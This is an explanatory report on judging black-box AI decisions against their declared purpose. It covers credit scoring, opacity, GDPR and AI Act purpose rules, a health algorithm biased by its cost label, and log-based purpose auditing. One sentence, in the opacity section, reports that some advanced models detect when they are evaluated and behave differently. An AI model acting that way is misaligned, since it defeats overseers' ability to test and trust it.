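# Judging AI decisions against their declared purpose when the model is a black box

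## The problem: a stated purpose and an unreadable decision

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions usually state what the system is for. For example, a bank tells its customers and its regulator that a model estimates credit risk, or a software company advertises an assistant that answers tax questions. A system's declared purpose is what its provider or user has said it is for, publicly or in a formal document. An output, a decision rule or a whole system has purpose compliance if it serves the declared purpose and no excluded purpose, such as unlawful discrimination.

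Overseers can check purpose compliance fairly directly when they can follow how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs, but with much of current AI they cannot. In a black-box model, people can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments use into five types: hand-coded rules, glass-box models (learned from data but still readable), black-box models, general-purpose models such as the large language models behind chatbots, and agentic systems, which take actions on someone's behalf. The difficulty starts with black-box models and also applies to language models and agents.

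### One refused loan

Suppose a lender states on its website and in its filings that its model estimates applicants' ability to repay. A woman applies for a loan. She spends 45% of her income on existing debts, has held an account for two years, and paid one bill late in the past year. The lender runs its model and refuses her. She asks whether the refusal was based on her ability to repay or on something else in the data, such as her neighbourhood or the hours at which she opens the lender's app. A regulator asks the lender the same question.

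American bank supervisors are now dealing with such cases. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026), the agency's term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. If a lender can't explain a denial, asked the group's director of AI, Evan LeFlore, "how can a bank claim its processes are credible?" (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). He assumes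 that a credible process needs an explanation for every refusal, which is debatable.

### From features to a score, and from a score to a decision

A credit model takes in features, which are facts about the applicant in numerical form. Logistic regression, a simple and long-established method, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With invented weights, and the three facts above, the sum might be:

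z = −2.5 + 3 × (share of income going to debts) + 0.6 × (late payments) − 0.2 × (years of history)

For this applicant, the sum is −2.5 + 1.35 + 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.95. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any such sum z into a number between 0 and 1, here 0.28. The lender treats this as a 28% chance that she will default.

A training program sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary values and compares each borrower's predicted probability of default, p, with what that borrower went on to do. It adds a penalty of −ln(p) for each borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for each who paid, then repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the total. A person still has to choose what the model should predict. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at the digital bank Nubank on 203 million records, each labelled by whether the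 customer was 65 days late on a payment six months later. That label records lateness, which can be caused by an inability to pay but also by a forgotten or disputed bill.

To turn the score into a decision, the lender needs a threshold, which is usually based on expected profit. If a repaid loan earns G, a default loses L, and the probability of default is p, lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L). A lender that earns 25 on a good loan of 100 and loses the whole 100 on a bad one should therefore refuse everybody above 0.20, including the applicant, at 0.28. If the lender instead earns 50 on a good loan, the threshold rises to 0.33 and she gets the money. Her ability to repay is the same (assuming the more expensive loan is no harder for her to pay back), so the refusal depended on the lender's margin as well as on what the lender says it estimates.

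With the regression, anyone can trace the refusal. Without the late payment, z drops to −1.55 and p to about 0.18, and the lender approves the loan. The applicant can then argue that the bill was never late, or that one late bill is weak evidence against her. A readable rule can still be non-compliant. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-coded rule that denies a benefit to anybody out of work for more than six months, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave. But an overseer who can read the rule can find the fault in it.

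### Why a deep network's weights are not reasons

Now suppose the lender replaces the regression with a deep neural network that also returns 0.28. The final step is still a weighted sum and a logistic function, but the inputs to the sum are now intermediate numbers instead of the features themselves. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the features and passes each through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative results into zero. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer's outputs go into the final sum.

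Nubank uses an AI system to judge whether existing customers would default if it raised their credit limits. The system is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, and it reads raw transactions. Each transaction becomes a short string of tokens: one for the direction of the money, one for the amount (in 21 brackets), three for the date, and the rest for fragments of the description. The network has 24 layers. In the larger of the two versions that Braithwaite and colleagues compared, with about 330 million weights, it condenses up to 2,048 tokens of a customer's history into a list of 1,024 numbers. Another network combines that list with 291 conventional features, such as credit-bureau scores and average spending, to produce one score. The system serves credit decisions for more than 100 million people.

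Every step in the network's calculation is arithmetic, and an engineer with access could print all of it for a single applicant. The printout would be a complete record of how the network produced the score, but it would contain nothing the applicant could dispute. In the regression, the weight of 0.6 applies to late payments, which are an identifiable fact. A typical weight in the network applies to the output of another unit, which mixes the outputs of hundreds more, and none of them stands for anything a loan officer would recognise. The regression also adds 0.6 for a late payment for every applicant, whereas in the network the effect of a late payment depends on what else is in the applicant's history, because the nonlinear functions let some combinations through and block others. So no single number gives the effect of a late payment, and nobody can pick out one weight and ask whether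 it serves the declared purpose.

People could at least inspect the hand-made features. Braithwaite and colleagues report that the bank could remove 90% of the hand-made transaction features that the network had made redundant, with no loss of performance. They also write that what such models learn "may not be obvious to data scientists".

Lenders accept unreadable decisions because the predictions are better. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. It used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Logistic regression reached 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. But under the network, a marginalised group's rate of favourable decisions was 58% of other applicants' rate, compared with 67% under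 the regression. At Nubank, the gain in AUC over a baseline of decision trees was 1.25% in relative terms, which the bank counts as three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade.

Visa and Featurespace have also trained networks on transaction histories, according to *CADENCE* (2026). *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the financial company Revolut that was tested on credit scoring, among other tasks. Its largest version has 1 billion weights. The model's inputs include customers' navigation inside the app, so the applicant's worry about her app habits is plausible, though *PRAGMA* notes that regulation limits which features a bank may use for certain decisions.

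### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Calling a model a "black box" can mean several things, and a regulator who wants to address the problem needs to know which. In 2016 Jenna Burrell identified three causes of algorithmic opacity, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates: deliberate secrecy, the observer's technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how machine-learning systems process data and how people reason.

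Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to fix, at least in principle. The lender has information that it won't disclose. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) calls this shallow opacity, because the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to. One example is COMPAS, a proprietary statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check the tool's method, but it let judges keep using it as long as it came with written warnings and was never the deciding factor. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed the tool if given access.

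Companies defend secrecy by saying that rivals would copy the model or that applicants would game it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, advise against taking either claim at face value, because secrecy also hides bad design and self-serving choices. Even where a claim is sound, it justifies secrecy only from particular audiences, so a lender can show a regulator information that it withholds from competitors.

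Lack of expertise is an obstacle for some readers and not others. The applicant may not understand the regression formula from earlier, while a statistician would need only a minute or two. Disclosure helps with this problem only if the information reaches someone who can read it, or if someone explains it in plain terms. The regulator can mostly solve the problem by hiring people with the right expertise.

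Opacity is hardest to remedy when a system is too complex even for experts, because full disclosure can still fail to explain its decisions. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) concludes that even an expert who has the source code, architecture, trained weights, and training and test data might find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision. The obstacle is partly size. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people who could follow such a system in principle can't do so in practice, because it has too many weights and connections. Reading 330 million weights at one per second would take more than ten years, and the reader still wouldn't know the reason for a decision. Rost accordingly treats disclosure as a full remedy for proprietary secrecy but only a partial one for complexity.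 He adds that some of the most advanced models detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently, a problem that access to the weights and training logs doesn't fix.

Cofone and Strandburg think that people exaggerate how far complexity prevents useful disclosure. A lender can reveal what it trained the network to predict, on what data, how often it errs and for which groups, even if no one can interpret the network's weights. They want regulators to treat uneven error rates as grounds for demanding more disclosure, and to make the lender explain them. They also point out that the lender chose the complexity, and that a more readable model is often almost as accurate, though Alcarva's figures suggest that the loss of accuracy is sometimes real. These disclosures help a regulator judge whether the model is sound overall, but they are much less useful to an applicant. She can learn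 that the network is right about most people and still not know whether it was right about her, or what in her file made the difference.

A lender that doesn't want to explain a decision can claim that its model is too complex to explain. If the lender's own engineers could explain the decision, the problem is secrecy rather than complexity.

### What the applicant and the regulator are asking for

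An explanation is an account of how or why an output came about, for example that a late payment pushed the score over the threshold. A justification is an account of why the output is acceptable, given the purpose and the rules that apply. In this example, the justification would be that late payments predict default, the lender may lawfully count them, and this one really happened. A lender can have an explanation without a justification. Müller argues that someone who asks why a bank turned down her credit card wants a justification in terms of reasons, not only a list of causes.

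Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. If the letter cites the late payment but the score came from her app habits, the letter is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Oversight is the examination of a system by someone who can demand answers and act on them. Rost, following the political theorist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three parts that fit the regulator's job well: information about what the lender did, a debate in which the lender has to justify it, and a judgment with consequences. All of this presupposes an overseer who can evaluate what the lender puts forward.

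Judging the applicant's refusal against the lender's stated purpose of estimating ability to repay raises three problems. The first is defining what it would mean for this refusal to serve that purpose, given that the lender trained its model on lateness and set its threshold by profit. The second is working out what the model's behaviour or internals can reveal about this one output, since the weights don't amount to reasons. The third is that the lender may not produce an adequate justification when asked, which this report calls a failed justification, and the regulator will still have to decide whether the refusal stands.

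## What a declared purpose is, and what complying with it means

A declared purpose can work as a standard only if the organisation states it before making the decisions it will be used to judge. Otherwise, a lender could refuse an applicant and then pick a purpose that the refusal serves. The purpose also has to be specific enough that at least some outputs would fail it. Existing declarations variously apply to the use of personal data, the use of an AI system, or the conduct of a language model.

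### Data protection law, the AI Act and behaviour documents

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the rule of purpose limitation, which *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides into two parts. Under purpose specification, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Under compatible use, it may not then process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Suppose the lender collected its customers' transaction records to run their accounts. Before training a credit model on them, it has to show that the new use is compatible with the old one or find another legal basis, such as consent. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect customer data with the explicit purpose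 of training models, so this situation is common.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists in its *Generative AI second call for evidence* what a specified purpose allows people to check. The list includes whether the organisation needs the data, whether it has told the people concerned, and whether they would reasonably expect the use. These checks all concern how data is handled, so a lender could pass them and still have a model that is bad at estimating who can repay.

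The EU's AI Act attaches the purpose to the system instead. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends for it, including the setting and conditions of that use. The evidence is what the provider says in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same article defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing performs badly. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk systems, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records, but it did not change the definition of intended purpose.

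Makers of language models publish a different kind of declaration. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how a model should behave, including whose instructions it should follow, when it should refuse, and what it should do when its aims conflict. They cover conduct in almost any task, whereas an intended purpose covers a particular use. Researchers have measured how closely models follow these documents, and an overseer could cite one to argue that an answer was dishonest or a refusal excessive. But it would help little in deciding whether a model that a lender uses is good at assessing applicants.

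### Purposes that every output satisfies

Suppose the lender had declared only that its model "supports responsible lending". The lender could then argue that a refusal protected the applicant from debt, or that an approval widened access to credit, so no score could show that the model had violated its declared purpose.

General descriptions of language models have the same defect. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for governments to keep registers of AI models, suggests that developers could easily supply an entry such as "This model generates strings of text based on prompts". Such an entry might help an official sort the register, but any text a language model writes complies with it, including false or dangerous text.

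An overseer can check whether a declared purpose could be breached before looking at any outputs, by asking the organisation to describe an output that would breach it. For example, a lender could declare that its model estimates the chance of an applicant falling 65 days behind on a payment within six months, and that it doesn't count sex or ethnic origin against anyone. If women got worse scores than men with the same finances and repayment record, the model would be in breach.

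A purpose can also be too narrow. If the lender declares that its model predicts only late payment, a customer who forgot a bill can't complain that the lender failed to comply with that purpose, and has to argue that the purpose itself is bad. A provider's stated purpose also largely determines whether its system counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which puts most of its obligations on high-risk uses such as recruitment. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), warn that a provider could pretend to have a harmless purpose to avoid those obligations. They want a supervisory authority to help decide what a system's purpose is, based on how people could use it.

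The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system's intended purpose as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, documentation and marketing, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. That gives providers a reason to write down exclusions, which an overseer can then enforce.

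### From a goal to a single output

Even a precise purpose goes through several steps before it affects anyone. The organisation chooses a measurable target to stand in for its goal. A training program fits a model to that target, and the model then produces an output about one person. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, set out what an organisation should disclose about this chain:

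- **Value transparency:** what the goal is, why it's worth pursuing and for whom, and what constraints (such as fairness) apply to it.
- **Translation transparency:** how the organisation turned the goal and the constraints into quantities that a computer can work with.
- **Performance transparency:** how well the model does on those quantities, and which measures and test data the organisation used to find out.

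The declared purpose can be wrong from the start if the organisation misdescribes its goal. The lender's declaration covers the score but omits the profit-based threshold, which affected the decision on the applicant as much as the score did. Loi and colleagues accept profit as a legitimate goal, but the lender would have to declare it.

Translating a goal into a target is risky because several targets could usually stand for the same goal. Loi and colleagues give the example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing. It could count a customer as lost if she brought in no revenue for a year, or only if she also took no flights. Only the first definition would count a woman who flew all year on promotional tickets as lost. Constraints need translating too. In another of their examples, a stadium uses face recognition to keep terrorists out, and the vendor trains the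 system to get as many identifications right as possible. This treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. Security experts might well object, but they can do so only if the vendor tells them how the system was trained.

The trained model may then miss its target. Loi and colleagues mention hospital data from Brazil and Japan, where the causes may differ, so good test results in one country may not hold in the other. A model can also score well overall while being wrong about a small group, because training usually reduces the total error and a small group contributes little to it.

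The last step is applying the model to one person. Predictions about what people will do are sometimes wrong, so a lender will refuse some applicants who are willing and able to repay. Staff can also apply a model inconsistently. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce life-saving resource by computerised lottery, until the head physician's son needs it and the person in charge gives it to him. They therefore want organisations to prove that they apply the same rule to everyone, and to announce when they retrain a model, since the same applicant might then get a different answer.

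### A health algorithm that predicted cost

In a well-documented case from American health care, an algorithm did not faithfully implement its declared purpose. Many hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so algorithms help to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used. That tool's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that the programme could manage them.

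The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, together with their insurance claims, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider them if they scored above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the algorithm for calibration, which here means that patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race:

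E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

In this formula, R is the score, Y is the outcome, and E is the average. The result depended entirely on which outcome the researchers used for Y. The algorithm did well when Y was the next year's medical costs. In the top 5% of scores, these costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But it did badly on health, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

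The cause was the label, the quantity the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was total medical spending. Sicker people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was about $1,801 a year lower than on white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this to obstacles to getting care, such as transport and work, and to problems between Black patients and the health system, such as mistrust and doctors' biases. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how much care Black patients needed. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this didn't help because the disparity was in the label.

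To estimate the effect on who got selected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is for an idealised correction, since the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was supposed to predict. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The high-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. Changing the label therefore made a large difference, though much less than one might expect from the simulation. It also made the model worse at finding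 expensive patients. The 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model.

No single output would have revealed the fault. A Black patient with five chronic conditions might score at the 96th percentile, just short of automatic selection, and that score may predict her costs well. A complete account of the calculation would list inputs such as her diagnoses, medications and past spending, all of which look relevant. To find the fault, the researchers had to compare the health records of thousands of patients with the same scores.

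The finding also depends on what the developer had declared. Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost a reasonable label in one respect, because the programmes are partly meant to save money. If the developer had said that its algorithm finds expensive patients, the scores would have complied with that purpose, and critics would have had to object to the purpose itself.

### The system, the rule and the single output

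The health algorithm failed its purpose even though many of its outputs were right. For example, a White patient with six chronic conditions whom it selected did need the care. An overseer therefore has to judge compliance at three levels. The first is the individual output, which is the score or decision about one person. The second is the decision rule, which is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs and complies if it serves the purpose across the population. The third is the system, which is the rule and everything around it, including how the organisation uses the outputs and who acts on them.

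More often, a rule complies with its declared purpose even though an individual output fails. Even a good credit model will lead the lender to refuse some people who would have repaid. Loi and colleagues argue that consistent use of a well-designed model justifies these refusals too, but the predictions about those people are still wrong.

Compliance is hard to define for a single output. The applicant's score was 0.28, so if the model is well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 people with her score would repay. If a refusal complied only when the applicant would have defaulted, most refusals at that score would not comply, even though the lender had estimated the risk correctly and acted on it. The alternative is that a refusal complies if the lender based it on grounds that bear on ability to repay and on no excluded ground. This is fairer to the lender and closer to what the applicant asked.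 But the overseer can't apply this definition without knowing the grounds, which are hidden in a black-box model.

A rule can also comply with its declared purpose while the system that uses it does not. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe a hypothetical university hospital that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from patients' voices, in order to improve treatment. An insurance company then acquires the model and runs it on people who phone its hotline. The model may be as accurate as before, but the insurer is using it to price or refuse insurance, whereas the patients gave their recordings to improve psychiatric care.

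Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors, who had a say in who entered the care programme, corrected only a small part of the rule's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores, at that band's actual enrolment rate, would have given 18.3%. Picking the patients a model predicted to be sickest within each band would have given 26.9%. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that human review fixes a faulty rule.

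### Understanding a system through its design

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people can understand a system even when it is complex. He argues that people build every system for some purpose and decide that it is fit for use. They must have had reasons, and an overseer can ask for them. People can understand a system through its design (what its makers built it to do, how, and why they chose that way over another) or through its inputs, outputs and effects in the world, without following the arithmetic. Some organisations apply machine learning to whatever data they have without deciding what the result is for. Kroll thinks the resulting systems are hard to understand only because their owners chose to work that way, and he calls deploying inadequate technology malpractice.

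The health algorithm supports much of Kroll's argument. Without looking at the model's internals, anyone who had asked the developer what label it used would have learned that it was cost, and could have guessed that cost might not match need. Measuring the damage required records of patients' health, the kind of evidence Kroll recommends gathering once a system is in use.

The main objection is that a design describes what people meant to build, and a learned model may do something else. The training program keeps whatever patterns lower the error, and nobody reviews them one by one. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned that well-dressed borrowers tend to earn more. He says evaluators should reject it, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. They can do that if the model is a regression with a feature for clothing. But a network that reads raw transactions, as Nubank's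 does, might pick up the same pattern from purchases at particular shops. No design document would mention that pattern, and the evaluators would have to discover it before they could reject it. Kroll accepts that audits can never be guaranteed to uncover a system's full mechanism.

The gap between design and use is even wider for language models. *AI Model Registries* notes that developers train models such as GPT-4 to predict the next word, while people use them to generate long texts. An overseer who knows the training objective can tell very little from it about whether an assistant built on the model gives correct tax advice.

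Kroll is right about the goal, the label and the threshold, because people chose them and can be asked to defend them. His argument is much weaker for the patterns a model learned, which nobody chose. To find out about those patterns, an overseer has to test the model's behaviour or examine its internals.

### Binding a trained model to a purpose

The insurer in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example could obtain the voice model quite easily under current European law. The GDPR covers personal data, and the researchers had anonymised theirs. Regulators don't usually treat a model's weights as personal data either. The GDPR applies again when the insurer scores a caller, but people who want insurance often have little choice about consenting. Even where purpose limitation applies, the organisation that wants to reuse the data itself assesses whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one.

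Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would extend purpose limitation to models. Under their rule, people could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was originally collected. A parallel rule for datasets would require anyone who trains a model to prove why the data was collected and to keep to that purpose, even if the data is now anonymous. Developers would also have to assess a model's other possible uses, including unintended ones, and register the model with a public authority if any of those uses were high-risk. The authority could forbid them to publish the weights and instead require hosted access, where the developer runs the model and controls who may query it.

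This would give an overseer a purpose that stays with the model when it changes hands. The insurer would be in breach no matter how accurate the model was. But the proposal restricts only how people use a model, not what the model has learned. A lender that used its credit model only for credit would comply, even if the scores depended on applicants' neighbourhoods.

General-purpose models are a harder case because their developers sell them for a wide range of tasks. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told the ICO not to apply purpose limitation to these models at all, since by definition nobody knows all their potential uses. According to *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle*, the regulator received 46 responses to its consultation and kept its position that the principle applies. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also want their rule to cover models that anyone can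 download and adapt. But they define a model's permitted uses by the purposes for which people collected its training data, and text from across the internet has no single purpose of that kind. A developer could declare that its model produces text, which rules out no use of it, or list the permitted uses and lose much of what makes the model worth buying.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a provider intends every use that it fails to prevent. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, thinks a provider could argue that never designing its system for a particular high-risk use is different from not preventing that use (CEE Legal Matters, *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*). The Commission's draft guidelines suggest otherwise, since they would count a provider's silence against it.

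A general-purpose model often gets a specific purpose only when another company builds a product on it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, consider a recruitment system that uses an outside company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Under the AI Act, the company that builds the recruitment system must show that it meets the requirements, but the language model's maker holds much of the technical information needed and may not share it. The company can therefore state exactly what its product is for but may be unable to document how the model scores applicants.

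## Testing for purpose from behaviour alone

When a company can't document how its model scores applicants, an overseer may have little to examine except the system's behaviour. Hospitals have long had the same problem with their staff. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, lets employees use a patient's record for purposes such as treatment and billing, but not for gossip. The access log shows an auditor who opened which record, but not why.

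In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) worked out what such an auditor can conclude. Earlier software for enforcing these rules relied on people to label each action or job role with a purpose. Tschantz and colleagues asked what would make a label correct. They were writing about people and organisations, but their result about the limits of behavioural evidence also matters for black-box models.

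### Actions as parts of a plan

On this account, an action is for a purpose if the agent chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. If a doctor orders a test to find out what is wrong with a patient, the test is for diagnosis even if it reveals nothing.

The plan must also contain no redundant steps. Tschantz and colleagues count a step as redundant if leaving it out, and doing everything else the same, would have served the purpose just as well. Requiring every step to be necessary would be too strict. Suppose a doctor has to consult one of two equally good specialists. Neither specialist is necessary, since the other would do, but whichever one he consults, he does so for diagnosis.

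They make this precise with a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of an agent who makes decisions step by step under uncertainty. An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a), a number for how much action a achieves in state s;
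- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it.

The reward represents the purpose. To model a doctor who wants to treat patients, the auditor gives each action a reward for its contribution to treatment. To model one who wants money, she keeps everything else and replaces that reward with a financial one. The most that an agent can expect to achieve from state s onwards is

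V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where the sum covers every state s′ that could come next. A strategy assigns an action to each state, and it is optimal if it achieves V(s) from every state. Discounting rules out pointless steps before a reward, because they delay it, but pointless steps after the last reward cost nothing. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action for stopping, with a reward of zero, and reject any optimal strategy that carries on where another optimal strategy would have stopped.

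### A doctor who refers patients to his own practice

In the main example, a hospital doctor also owns a private practice that offers a special analysis of X-rays. He X-rays a patient, sends her record to his practice, and then makes a diagnosis. The rules allow such referrals only for treatment, and the auditor suspects that he made this one for profit.

In the auditor's model, the doctor can make a diagnosis directly from 90% of X-rays. The other 10% are inconclusive, and he has to send them to his practice, whose analysis leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. The only reward is 12, for making a diagnosis.

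Suppose this patient's X-ray was clear. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.9, counting from the X-ray, an immediate diagnosis is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If the doctor first sends the record to his practice, the diagnosis is delayed by a step and is worth 0.9² × 12 = 9.72. No optimal plan for treatment includes the referral, so the auditor has proved a violation.

In general, the auditor compares two sets of sequences of states and actions. The first contains every sequence that could have produced the log, and there may be several if the log has gaps. The second contains every sequence that could result, allowing for chance, when an agent follows an optimal, non-redundant plan for treatment. If the two sets share no sequence, the doctor was not acting only for treatment.

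*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) gives an algorithm that does this without listing either set. It first checks that the logged behaviour is possible in the model. Then it searches the log for any action that achieves less than V(s), or that leads to no further reward when the agent could have stopped. One such action shows that the behaviour doesn't fit the purpose.

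### What the log can and cannot prove

Now suppose the X-ray was inconclusive. Sending the record is then the best plan for treatment, so the auditor finds no violation. But the referral also fits a plan for profit. If the practice earns a fee whenever it reaches a diagnosis, a doctor who cared only about money would have taken the same X-ray, sent the same record and made the same diagnosis. (In the original example the fee comes from the referral itself. Strictly, a doctor who wanted only that fee would have no reason to go on and make the diagnosis, so the fee has to depend on the diagnosis for the example to work.)

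A log consistent with treatment therefore doesn't show that the doctor acted for that purpose. In almost any realistic situation, some other purpose would lead to the same behaviour, so Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an "only for" rule. They don't think this matters much, because a doctor whose behaviour fits a treatment plan is acting correctly, even if for the wrong reasons.

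Decisions that fit the declared purpose are reassuring only about the kinds of cases in the log. A doctor who wants to treat patients and a doctor who wants fees both refer the patient when an X-ray is inconclusive. When the X-ray is clear, the first makes the diagnosis himself and the second still refers the patient. If about one X-ray in ten is inconclusive, the first refers about one patient in ten and the second refers everyone. An auditor who has seen only inconclusive cases can't predict what either doctor will do when the X-ray is clear. Anyone who tests a model on some inputs and then relies on it for others has the same problem.

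The result reverses for a rule that forbids a purpose, such as "referrals must not be for profit". The auditor compares the log with what a profit-seeking doctor would do. If a doctor reads a clear X-ray himself and passes up the fee, no optimal plan for profit could have produced his behaviour, so the auditor can conclude that he complied. If he refers a patient, the log may fit a plan for profit, but this doesn't prove that he made the referral for profit.

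| Rule | The log fits no plan for the named purpose | The log fits a plan for the named purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | Violation proved | Undecided |
| Not for profit | Compliance proved | Undecided |

Many logs will fall in the right-hand column. For not-for rules, Tschantz and colleagues suggest that auditors investigate only the logs that fit the forbidden purpose and no allowed one. Auditors would then not investigate a doctor for referring a patient with an inconclusive X-ray, because the doctor can always say he did it for treatment.

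Because of this deniability, they suggest that organisations sometimes shouldn't try to enforce purposes directly. A hospital could forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. Both rules would block some useful referrals, but an auditor can check them from the log. A lender could similarly ban particular inputs to its model, such as applicants' behaviour inside its app. It is much easier for an overseer to verify that a model doesn't receive an input than to verify what the model uses it for.

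### Optimal planners, correct models and single purposes

The proofs assume, among other things, that the doctor plans optimally, which people often don't. Under an only-for rule, a doctor who honestly tried to treat his patient but chose a second-best plan would be in violation. Under a not-for rule, the auditor would wrongly clear a doctor who pursued profit half-heartedly, because his behaviour wouldn't match the optimal plan for profit. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend extra scrutiny of behaviour that fits no allowed purpose and serves the forbidden one to some degree.

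The auditor's model of the environment also has to be right. The X-ray example assumes that a second opinion never improves a diagnosis. If the practice's analysis made a diagnosis worth more than 13.3 instead of 12, the referral would be the better plan even when the X-ray was clear (0.9² × 13.4 is about 10.9), and the finding of a violation would no longer hold. So a doctor accused of a violation can dispute the model, and the auditor has to defend its numbers with medical evidence.

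Building such a model is hard even for a small problem. Tschantz and colleagues considered a regional database of medical records, which doctors may read only for treatment, and asked when a doctor may read the record of someone who might never become his patient. He could instead spend the time on general study, which helps him treat everyone. If the chance that a given patient came next was 1 in 10,000, reading her record had to improve her treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. If the chance was 1 in 100, it had to improve her treatment about 97 times as much. On a 2012 laptop, one audit of a version with 64 states took up to 27 seconds, and one with 625 states took up to 70 minutes. Tschantz and colleagues don't expect doctors to do these calculations, but a hospital could do them in advance and turn the results into a simple instruction, such as not to read a record unless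 the patient is much more likely than average to need care.

The account also works best when the agent has one purpose at a time. Tschantz and colleagues describe a man from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He could drive to either city, but he has time for both only if he flies. One test of what the flights were for is whether he would have taken them with only one of the two purposes. He would have driven instead, so each flight seems to be for both purposes. That would suggest that the conference should help pay for his flight to New York, which is absurd. Tschantz and colleagues leave the problem unsolved.

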